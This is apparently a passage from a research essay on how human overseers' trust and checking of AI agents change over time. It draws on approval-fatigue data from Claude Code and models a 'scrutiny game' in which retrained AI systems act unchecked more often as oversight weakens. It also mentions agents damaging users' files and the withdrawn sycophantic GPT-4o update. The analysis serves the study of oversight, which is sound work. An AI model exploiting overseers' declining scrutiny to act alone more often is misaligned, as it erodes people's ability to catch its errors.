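The model also implies that trust changes more slowly as results accumulate, because each new result moves the average less, much like the shrinking step sizes in Borkar's theorem. Suppose an overseer who weighs successes and failures equally has seen 1,000 results from an AI that is right 95% of the time, and the developer replaces it with one that is right 80% of the time. Her trust takes another 1,000 results to fall halfway to its new level. This is an extrapolation, because Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability stays constant and leave learning robots for future work. Real people probably forget old results, which would make their trust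 change faster than the model predicts.

The model doesn't fit four of the 39 people, who reported very low trust almost throughout, or others whose trust rose and fell without settling.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) gives a sense of how quickly a single failure lowers trust. Thirty people worked with a robot on two tasks and rated their trust from 0 to 100. In the first task, average trust was 76.5 after a success and 57.0 after a failure, which was lower than before the task began. An apology from the robot, with a sad face, raised it to 65.6. In the second task, trust was 74.2 after a success, fell to 54.1 after another failure, and then recovered to 61.0. Trust fell by about 20 points each time and regained less than half of that loss within the session.

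The size of each change in trust also depends on the overseer's own ability. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a success by the automation raised trust more when the person had failed the task herself. The paper found weaker evidence that a failure by the automation lowers trust more when the person could have done the task. Trust may therefore grow fastest on work the overseer can't do, which is also the work she is least able to check.

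An overseer can also lose trust without having a bad experience herself. *TIP* (2023) models trust in teams with several people and several robots. Its model is inspired by reputation systems, which let a buyer learn about a seller she has never dealt with. One team's accident could similarly change how much other teams trust the same AI.

### Failures that nobody notices

The people in the drone and robot experiments saw the results straight away, but an overseer often sees a failure only if she checks. When she checks less, she also loses the evidence that would make her more careful.

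We can add this to Guo and Yang's model. Suppose an AI fails on 20% of tasks, and the overseer counts unchecked work as successful and weighs failures 2.5 times as heavily as successes. Each time her trust settles, she sets the share of work she checks equal to her distrust (one minus her trust). If she starts by checking half the work, she notices failures on 10% of tasks. Her distrust settles at 0.22, so she checks 22% of the work next. She then notices fewer failures, and her checking falls to 10% and then 5%, although the AI still fails on 20% of tasks.

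Failures that become apparent without a check limit this decline. If 30% of unchecked failures do so, perhaps because a program crashes, her checking rate settles at about 19%. Her distrust of the AI then depends heavily on how visible its mistakes are, which can differ a lot between software and, say, medical notes.

### What people do as they use an agent more

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the largest source of data on oversight outside the laboratory. When Anthropic first studied it, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

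More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's prompt and the point where it stops. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but only some interruptions are corrections. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

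The longest runs got longer too. At the 99.9th percentile, a turn lasted under 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. But a seven-day average would also blur any jump at a release, as would users switching to new models gradually. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

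#### Did individual users change?

The comparison between new and experienced users mixes changes in individual users with differences between users. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged at least about five a day. Suppose a fifth of new users always auto-approve, the rest never do, and nobody changes. If the auto-approvers are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate will still rise from 20% among new users to 40% among those who reach 750 sessions. Anthropic's post doesn't describe any correction for this.

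Better models could also explain part of the rise, because people with many sessions had done more of their work with later versions. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, as we would expect if people had less to correct.

Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to separate these influences in about 400,000 sessions, using Claude to rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. After controls for the month, the model family, the kind and value of the work and the user's occupation, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps that compounds to about 41%, far less than the raw difference of 140%, so most of the raw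 gap seems to come from the other factors. The analysis provides only indirect evidence about the effect of experience with the tool, since an expert at the task may be new to the tool.

Default settings also affect how much overseers check. A user who tires of approval prompts can turn them off once and is never prompted to turn them back on, so auto-approval would tend to accumulate even if her trust stopped growing after the first week. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default, with a week's notice, so that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in a mode where an automated classifier screens the agent's actions instead of the user (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A developer can thus reduce how much overseers check across a whole product faster than they would on their own.

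Some of the rise in auto-approval is probably real learning, but the doubling likely overstates how much a typical user changed. A study that followed the same people over time and recorded their default settings and model versions would give a better estimate.

### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate alone doesn't show careless oversight, since most prompts probably concern routine commands. Plans may also be easier to disagree with than commands, and users can reject a plan without suspecting that it is dangerous.

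Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the clearest evidence that scrutiny can fall within a single session, but it has limits. The testers worked in a prepared environment, so their own files weren't at risk. Testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the group that had seen 50 may have included more careless people from the start. And Anthropic published the result in support of its new default. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real, but asks for more outside evidence for Anthropic's separate claim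 that it blocked attacks hidden in content the agent reads. The fatigue is unsurprising given earlier research on security warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes in its review of that research that repeated exposure can reduce the attention people pay to warnings.

Fatigue can also have lasting effects, because a tired reviewer may write a standing rule that approves actions automatically, and the rule stays in force after she has rested, until she deletes it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

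*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the user was approving. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The reports leave out sessions where nothing went wrong, so we can't use them to measure how much auto-approval raises the risk. They do suggest that some overseers stop reading prompts because they learn little from them.

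Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of an agent's changes, less often approved several sensitive types of action without close review. Having something concrete to look at may slow the decline in scrutiny, though careful developers may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

### When an update breaks what users have learned

Experienced overseers also learn where an AI tends to fail and concentrate their checking there. When a new model replaces it, that knowledge can suddenly be wrong.

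In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people make repeated decisions with an AI's recommendations and learn from the results when to rely on it. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate one. If the new AI made mistakes on cases that the old one had handled reliably, the person and the AI together could do worse than before.

Suppose a reviewer handles 100 cases. The old model gets all 80 ordinary cases right and half of the 20 unusual ones. She has learned this, so she accepts the ordinary cases and checks every unusual one, and no mistakes get through. The new model makes five mistakes instead of ten, but four of them are on ordinary cases, which she doesn't check, so those four get through. She may also be slow to find out, because she has no reason to check ordinary cases.

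Bansal and colleagues measured this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example, if the new model's fifth mistake is on a case that the old one also got wrong, the score is 86 out of 90, or about 96%. They also proposed retraining with a penalty for mistakes on cases that the old model got right. The developer then gives up some accuracy for an update that overseers can adapt to more easily.

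It isn't clear how strongly this applies to language models. Their mistakes depend on wording and context, so users may never learn a pattern as clear as the one in the experiment, and an update would then disrupt less of what they had learned. The smooth growth in Claude Code's longest runs is consistent with this, but run length doesn't measure whether people relied on the agent in the right places. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing or planning, explained only 2.1%. This could mean many developers apply one general level of trust to everything. However, 70.3% of the variation was unexplained, and some of it may reflect what individual developers know about where their own agents fail.

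### How checking habits spread or die out

An individual's habits also depend on what the people around her do. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) combines decision theory with evolutionary game theory, which Couto and colleagues applied to lenders and applicants. Its five strategies range from accepting a conclusion only after working through the reasoning oneself to accepting the AI's output by default unless an error is obvious. In between, the user works with the AI in several rounds, audits its output before use, or checks only when the stakes are high.

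A user's next strategy depends on her current strategy, her history and her priorities. It also depends on how much she trusts the AI, how noticeable its errors are, and how burdensome checking feels. A user who mainly wants to understand the material will delegate more as her trust rises and return to checking when errors appear. If she mainly wants output, she is likely to settle on accepting everything, because fluent answers hide the errors that would change her mind.

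At the group level, Hila models the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, each person does better by delegating without checks, because this saves effort and the errors fall mostly on everyone else. But if everyone does this, they are all worse off than if everyone had checked. The same problem kept the many overseers of a shared model near the Nash outcome in the scrutiny game.

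Hila then adds a benefit from doing what others do, to explain how delegation could lock in:

$U(n) = \dfrac{P(n)}{C} + r\,n$.

Here $n$ is the number of people who delegate, $P(n)$ is the quality of the results, $C$ is the effort involved, and $r$ is the gain from working the same way as everyone else. Quality eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the output, but the gain $rn$ can keep them delegating anyway.

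As an invented example, let $n$ now be the share of people who delegate, and suppose delegating earns $1 - 0.5n + 0.4n$, or $1 - 0.1n$. Checking earns 0.7 plus 0.4 times the share who check, which is $1.1 - 0.4n$. The two are equal when a third of people delegate. Below that share, checking earns more and delegation dies out. Above it, delegation spreads to everyone, and each person earns 0.9, compared with 1.1 if everyone checked. A single person who went back to checking would then earn only 0.7. Near the threshold the two payoffs are almost the same, so habits would change slowly there, and a population about to tip could appear stable.

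Hila also describes two alternatives to delegation lock-in. In one, a lasting minority of careful users stops the whole population from delegating. In the other, institutions impose audits, penalties and rules about recording where work came from. Hila thinks open discussion within a group is likely to support checking, while merely seeing how fast others work pushes people toward delegation.

The model is conceptual, with no data, simulation or unit of time, so it gives reasons to expect lock-in but no estimate of how long it would take or how common it would be. If lock-in occurred, the population would stop responding to the AI's behavior, and the AI-led outcome would lose the restraint that made it good for overseers.

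### Estimated adaptation times

These figures come from different people, products and tasks, so they are rough guides to the order of magnitude.

| What changes | Estimated time | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after a failure the overseer sees | One interaction | *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* | 30 people and two short tasks |
| Trust in an AI of constant quality | Under 100 trials, or about an hour | Guo and Yang | People saw every result at once |
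| Trust after the AI's reliability changes | As many results as she has already seen, to get halfway | Calculated from the model of Guo and Yang | Assumes equal weights and no forgetting |
| Attention to approval prompts | About 50 prompts | Anthropic, tester study | Run for the company, with nothing of the testers' own at risk |
| Use of full auto-approval | Hundreds of sessions, or about five months for the heaviest users | Anthropic, usage data | Those who stay may differ from those who leave |
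| Standing rules that skip approval | About six months for half of the remaining users to adopt one | Extrapolated from Anthropic's growth figure | Assumes a steady rate and a stable group of users |
| Checking norms in a population | Unknown | Hila | No data or unit of time |

Overseers are most likely to adapt faster than the developer when a model stays in use for months and its mistakes show up quickly. A programmer whose tests fail within minutes can adjust her trust and attention many times before the next model arrives. But her use of auto-approval changes over months, so in that respect she and the developer may adapt at about the same speed.

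Human overseers probably adapt more slowly than the model when its developer retrains it every few hours, as Cursor does with Composer. Even then, an overseer can tire within a single cycle, so her attention may change faster than the model while her settings change more slowly. Overseers are also likely to be slower when mistakes take months to surface, as they can in medicine or regulation, or when an institution has to revise a rule before anyone may check less or more. When the developer controls the default setting, as Anthropic did in August 2026, it can change the overseers' scrutiny as well as the model, so we can infer little about who leads from the two sides' natural speeds.

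## How deployment cadence shifts the outcome

The longer a developer waits between deployments, the more the overseers react to the current model before the next one arrives. In the scrutiny game, if the developer fits each model to the latest log, deployment cadence changes how quickly and smoothly the two sides reach the Nash equilibrium, but not the equilibrium itself. If the developer instead judges each version by its results at the end of the interval, a longer interval moves the outcome from Nash toward the AI-led equilibrium.

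### Retraining on the latest log

Suppose overseers adjust their scrutiny once a week, each time closing 10% of the gap between its current level and their best response, $s = a$. The 10% is chosen for easy arithmetic. After $N$ weeks with the same model, a fraction $q = 0.9^N$ of the gap remains, which is 90% after one week, 66% after four and 6% after 26.

Every $N$ weeks the developer trains a new model on the last week's log. If scrutiny in that week was $s_k$, the new model acts alone at the rate $1 - s_k$. By the end of the next interval, scrutiny has moved to

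$s_{k+1} = (1-q)(1-s_k) + q\,s_k = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,s_k$.

For any cadence, the only fixed point is $s = 1/2$, the Nash equilibrium. Each deployment multiplies the distance from that point by $2q - 1$.

| Weeks between deployments | Gap remaining, $q$ | Distance from Nash multiplied by | Deployments until a tenth or less is left | Weeks this takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 11 | 11 |
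| 4 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 1 | 7 |
| 13 | 0.25 | −0.49 | 4 | 52 |
| 26 | 0.06 | −0.87 | 17 | 442 |

A seven-week interval works so well because the overseers and the new model start equally far from Nash, on opposite sides. If logged scrutiny is 0.3 below Nash, the new model acts alone 0.3 above it. Overseers then move toward the model, and after about seven weeks they are halfway there, at Nash. With a longer interval they overshoot, and the next model overshoots in the other direction.

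When a new model is deployed every 26 weeks, the swings are large. If overseers checked 20% of the work in the last log, the next model acts alone 80% of the time. By the time that model is replaced, overseers check 76% of its work, so the replacement acts alone only 24% of the time. The model after that acts alone 73% of the time. Someone who saw only one of these models might conclude that the developer had become reckless or timid, although the training method never changed.

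The swings depend on training only on the last week's data. If the developer trains on the whole 26-week log and the model can't tell early weeks from late ones, the model fits the average scrutiny over the interval. Including the older data steadies the process even though they are out of date, and each deployment roughly halves the distance from Nash instead of reducing it by 13%.

Old data can also do harm, because overseers keep adjusting to the old model while developers train and test the new one, which usually takes time after the log closes. With a seven-week cadence and a four-week delay, each deployment again only halves the distance on average, whereas without the delay a single deployment almost removes it.

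### Deploying after every update or after many

Researchers have studied the same choice in performative prediction, where the goal of retraining is a stable model, one that best fits the data it produces.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner et al., 2020) compares two deployment schedules. Under greedy deployment, the developer makes one small update from a single data point, then deploys the result. Under lazy deployment, the developer makes many updates offline before deploying, using data gathered while the current model is in use. The number of updates can grow over time, for example in proportion to $k^\alpha$ before the $k$-th deployment.

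Both schedules converge to the stable model if the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is below $\gamma/\beta$, which full retraining also requires. Here $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves, and $\beta$ limits how fast its slope can change. Above that threshold, even gradient descent with perfect knowledge of the current data can fail to converge, whatever its step sizes.

As $\varepsilon$ approaches the threshold, lazy deployment slows down less than greedy deployment because its offline updates use data that stay the same until the next deployment. For greedy deployment, the bound on the squared distance from the stable model eventually shrinks like $1/\left((\gamma - \varepsilon\beta)^2 k\right)$. If $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.9 requires about 64 times as many greedy deployments to reach the same bound.

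Lazy deployment also uses fewer deployments and more data than greedy deployment. Suppose a developer wants to cut the squared error by a factor of 100. With greedy deployment, the bounds call for about 100 times as many deployments and data points. With lazy deployment and $\alpha = 2$, they call for about 10 times as many deployments and 1,000 times as many data points. That could be a good exchange for a company with plentiful logs and an expensive release process.

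The simulation results were consistent with the bounds. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated an average that shifted with the published estimate, greedy deployment did better at low sensitivity and lazy deployment did better at high sensitivity. In a simulated credit-scoring task with sensitivity far above the threshold, lazy deployment did much better, and longer intervals between deployments improved it further.

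These results assume a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) drops that assumption and proves a weaker kind of convergence, to a point where the average gradient on the model's own data is nearly zero. With greedy deployment, the leftover error is proportional to $\varepsilon$. With lazy deployment, it is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and shrinks as the intervals get longer. Such a point could still be a poor solution, since a near-zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum.

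In all of this work, the population reacts fully as soon as a model is deployed. Lazy deployment helps because it provides more data per model, not because it gives people time to adapt. We therefore can't infer from its benefits how long a developer should wait for slow overseers.

### Populations that adapt gradually

Brown and colleagues gave the population a memory, which brings their model closer to the oversight problem. In one of their examples, the population closes a fixed share of its remaining gap in each round, as the overseers do here.

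They prove that retraining in every round converges if $\varepsilon(1 + \beta/\gamma) < 1$, where $\varepsilon$ now limits how strongly the population's next state depends on both the model and its own previous state. With $\beta = \gamma$, as in the scrutiny game, $\varepsilon$ must be below one half. The overseers' next state puts a weight of $q$ on their old scrutiny and $1 - q$ on the model. One of those weights is always at least one half, so the theorem never covers the scrutiny game, although the game settles at every cadence in the table.

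The condition is stricter than necessary for the scrutiny game, but it can't be relaxed in general. In a counterexample, an outcome $d$ moves to $1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon\theta$ when the developer deploys the prediction $\theta$, and retraining sets $\theta$ equal to the last outcome. Each round multiplies the change in $\theta$ by $2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the predictions diverge, although without the memory term $\varepsilon d$ the change would shrink by 40% each round. Waiting for the population to settle before retraining wouldn't help, because the settled outcome moves by 1.5 for every unit of change in the prediction.

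In the counterexample, a higher prediction raises the outcome, which raises the next prediction, whereas more unchecked action by the AI raises scrutiny, which lowers the next model's unchecked action. If the overseer instead trusted the AI more as it acted alone more often, the process would be closer to the counterexample, and a slow memory could then make it less stable.

Brown and colleagues also studied a developer who waits until the population has nearly settled before retraining. Their bound on the rounds needed to reach a given precision grows with the square of the number of digits wanted. If the developer retrains every round, the bound grows only in proportion to that number.

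One experiment tested this on simulated loan applications, using three groups of 18,357 applicants each. The first group reacted to the current model, the second to the previous one and the third to the one before that. Retraining every three rounds needed fewer retrainings than retraining every round when applicants could change their features only a little or moderately, but retraining every round took less time at every setting. Over the first ten rounds, the group that reacted first received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest group, whichever schedule the developer used.

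In the scrutiny game, by contrast, waiting up to seven weeks saves both retrainings and time. Here again, the overseers' reaction pushes the AI back, so a longer wait cancels part of the error. A developer who doesn't know the direction of the reaction can't tell which case applies.

### A simulated overseer who overrides the AI

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends these schedules to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards over a sequence of actions. Its test happens to resemble human oversight. One agent steers a character across a grid, and a second agent can override each move at a penalty of 0.05. The second agent has somewhat different goals, because about 30% of the ordinary and hazardous squares on its map were redrawn at random. At first it never intervenes.

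After each deployment, the second agent mixes its previous policy with a new one that favours its best reply to the first agent. The new policy gets weight $w$, so a larger $w$ means faster adaptation. After three rounds with the same model, about 61% of the second agent's old policy remains at $w = 0.15$, compared with 12.5% at $w = 0.5$.

Rank and colleagues compared three schedules:

- The first retrains after every round.
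- The second waits $k$ rounds and trains on data from the last one.
- The third also waits, but trains on data from all $k$ rounds and takes more from the recent ones.

With $k = 3$ and their usual setting, the third schedule takes 30% of its data from the first round, 33% from the second and 37% from the third. It approached its final policy fastest at $w = 0.15$ and $0.5$, and in further tests at $0.85$ and $0.95$. The last result surprised them because old data should matter least when the other agent adapts almost at once. They attribute it to the larger number of samples, which made each retraining less noisy.

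That agrees with the scrutiny game, where training on the whole log damped the swings, although the mechanism is different. The game has no noise, and the older data help by cancelling part of the overshoot.

The theory also distinguishes how strongly the environment depends on the deployed policy from how strongly it depends on its own past. When its past matters much more, as it would for overseers with firm habits, the schedules that wait can guarantee convergence with a weaker correction term in training. The correction makes the learning problem easier to analyse but pulls the policy away from the one that maximises reward.

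Rank and colleagues measured the distance between each policy and the average policy at the end of its own run, so a method could have scored well while converging to a bad policy. They also checked the rewards, which were similar across methods. But all three schedules are designed to find a stable policy rather than the one a leader would choose.

### Judging a version after overseers have reacted

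To lead, the developer has to compare versions by their results after a wait. As with offline training, if those results include a fraction $k$ of the overseers' reaction, the two sides settle at $1/(2+k)$. In the last week of an $N$-week trial $k$ is $1 - q$, so

$a = \dfrac{1}{3-q}$.

| Weeks before judging | Share of the reaction included | Where $a$ and $s$ settle | Overseer's cost | AI's payoff |
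|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.363 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.43 | 0.336 | 0.154 |
| 13 | 75% | 0.36 | 0.298 | 0.165 |
| 26 | 94% | 0.34 | 0.283 | 0.167 |

Both sides gain from a longer wait, but most of the developer's gain comes in the first few months. Between 13 and 26 weeks, its payoff barely changes, while the overseer's cost still falls by about 5%. A developer that cared only about its own payoff might therefore stop waiting earlier than overseers would like.

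The table assumes that the developer uses only the last week's results. If the developer averages results over the whole trial, the early weeks make the measured reaction smaller. A four-week trial then leads to 0.45 instead of 0.43, and a 26-week trial to 0.37 instead of 0.34. A dashboard that reports a trial's average results could therefore make a long trial lead to about the same outcome as a much shorter one.

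Short tests can also lead a developer to reject a change that would raise its payoff later. Suppose the two sides are at Nash and the developer switches straight to the AI-led choice, $a = 1/3$. Its payoff drops from 0.125 to 0.111 because overseers are still checking half the work. As they check less, the payoff passes 0.125 in the third week and eventually reaches 0.167. The developer's cumulative payoff stays below what it would have earned at Nash until the fifth week, so it would discard the new version after a two-week trial.

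The survey *Performative Prediction* splits the total change in a model's loss into the change under present conditions and the change caused by moving people to new conditions, which it calls steering. Here the first change lowers the AI's payoff by 0.014 and steering raises it by 0.056, but ordinary retraining measures only the first.

How much steering matters depends on how strongly people react. Brown and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and the best long-run model is at most

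$\dfrac{2 L_z\,\varepsilon}{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$,

where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss can change with the data. If overseers barely react, $\varepsilon$ is small, the two models nearly coincide and the length of the trial hardly affects the outcome. The bound grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, so it says little about very responsive overseers.

In some problems, the Nash and leader-follower outcomes are the same even when people react. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a service that changes traffic by predicting journey times. The stable prediction is also the best one because it exactly matches the traffic it causes. The scrutiny game differs because at Nash the AI would still gain if overseers checked less.

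#### Why waiting is hard

Most of the theory doesn't address how long to wait. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the standard setup leaves people's reaction time unspecified. It assumes only that the data settle at some point after each deployment. Drivers might settle into new routes within hours of a change in their navigation app, while loan applicants might take years to learn how a new scoring model works.

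If the developer can learn only from real deployments and people adapt gradually, finding a good model could take impractically long. "We know of no solution to this problem," Kehrenberg and colleagues write. Some algorithms provably reach the best long-run model under the kind of lag in the scrutiny game, but proof of convergence doesn't guarantee that they are fast enough to use.

In the scrutiny game, overseers make 10% of their remaining adjustment each week, so they need 22 weeks to complete 90% of the full adjustment. Ten trials in a row would take more than four years, and the early ones would probably be out of date by the end. Ten separate groups of overseers, each with its own version, could run the trials at the same time and finish in 22 weeks, but only if the groups didn't influence one another.

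With a good simulation of overseers, the developer could deploy the long-run best model without waiting, though it would have to accept the poor first weeks just described. The simulation would have to include the slow part of the overseers' reaction, which is the hardest part to collect data on. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how real populations respond to a range of deployed models. Experiments in this field mostly use invented reactions, so they test the algorithms better than they test the assumptions about people.

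### An overseer who waits for the next model

The same reasoning applies to overseers who try out a level of scrutiny. An overseer whose results include a fraction $k$ of the AI's reaction settles at $(1+k)/(2+k)$, as before. If $r$ is the share of the AI's gap to its best response that remains when she judges the result, $k$ is $1 - r$ and she settles at

$s = \dfrac{2-r}{3-r}$.

Because the AI changes only when a new model arrives, $r$ drops in jumps. Suppose the overseer gives each trial four weeks, starts trials at random times and averages many results. If the developer retrains every 13 weeks, about 31% of her trials include a new model trained on her new level of scrutiny, so $r$ averages about 0.69 and she settles near 0.57. She settles near 0.54 if the developer retrains every 26 weeks. If it retrains every four weeks or more often, nearly every trial includes the AI's reaction,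 and she ends up close to 2/3.

An overseer who knows when the developer closes the log it trains on can change her scrutiny shortly before that date and judge the result after the new model arrives. If developers announced their training dates, hospitals and companies could much more easily learn how their checking affects the AI. This works only if the developer trains on recent data and the organisation supplies enough of it to make a difference.

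A shorter interval between deployments thus helps overseers lead, because they see more of the AI's reaction within a given trial and the developer has less time to observe the overseers' reaction. In the scrutiny game, though, overseers would do better with a slow developer that learned from long trials. Their cost is 0.283 when the developer judges versions after 26 weeks, compared with 0.333 when the overseers lead.

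### Actual release schedules

The main laboratories release models at intervals in the middle of this range. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, GPT-5.1 about 14 weeks later on 12 November, and GPT-5.2 about 4 weeks after that, on 11 December. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, Opus 4.1 about 11 weeks later on 5 August, and Opus 4.5 about 16 weeks after that, on 24 November.

Adapting at 10% a week, overseers would complete between a third and four fifths of their reaction over release intervals of 4 to 16 weeks. If developers judged each model by its last week in use, the outcome would lie between $a = 0.43$ and $a = 0.36$, well toward the AI-led equilibrium. But the release interval is only an upper limit on how long a developer can observe a model before replacing it. If a developer chooses between candidates in a two-week trial before release, only 19% of the reaction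 affects the choice, however long the winner stays in use, and the outcome is about $a = 0.46$.

Release dates are only a rough guide to training. A new model may differ from the old one mainly because of its size or pretraining data, rather than because of what overseers did with its predecessor. Developers can also change a model's behaviour between releases by changing its instructions or default settings.

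Cursor's five-hour cycle is at the other extreme. In that time, overseers who adapted at 10% a week would complete about 0.3% of their reaction, so a checkpoint judged by its own results would end up practically at Nash. They would meet about 34 checkpoints a week. If all the overseers checked more closely, the model could adapt to them long before they finished adjusting to it.

These conclusions depend on the 10% figure. Different parts of an overseer's behaviour adapt at very different speeds, so the same cadence can be too slow for one and too fast for another. If attention to approval prompts closed half its gap every day, less than 1% of the gap would remain after a week. Weekly retraining on the latest log would be slow by comparison, and each deployment would multiply the distance from Nash by about −0.98. If habits closed only 1% of their gap each week, a 13-week trial would include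 12% of the reaction and lead to $a = 0.47$, barely different from Nash.

#### The GPT-4o rollback

A short test can miss problems, as it did with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which test users preferred but the company withdrew within days. OpenAI reported afterwards that it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. In the scrutiny game, about 65% of the reaction would have occurred within ten weeks, but the tests before release were brief.

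Complaints began almost immediately after the release, so the tests missed some effects that weren't slow to appear. A small test group might not complain, because its members don't see one another's conversations and may not know that anything has changed. Once everyone had the new version, users could compare examples in public and notice the pattern. A longer trial with the same few users might also have missed this reaction, so a trial's size and the contact among its users matter as well as its length.

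The rollback also shortened the interval between deployments. In the scrutiny game, suppose a developer on a 26-week schedule trains a model on a log in which overseers checked 20% of the work, and deploys it to act alone 80% of the time. The AI's payoff starts at 0.32 and falls as overseers check more. In the fifth week it drops below 0.125, the AI's payoff at the Nash equilibrium. If the developer monitored the payoff and retrained at that point, overseers would have checked 45% of the work in the new log, and the next model would act alone about 55% of the time. Without monitoring, the developer would wait the full 26 weeks and then deploy a model that acts alone 24% of the time.

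This kind of monitoring detects only reactions that change something the developer measures. If ChatGPT's users had checked its answers a little less each month without complaining, nothing would have triggered a rollback.
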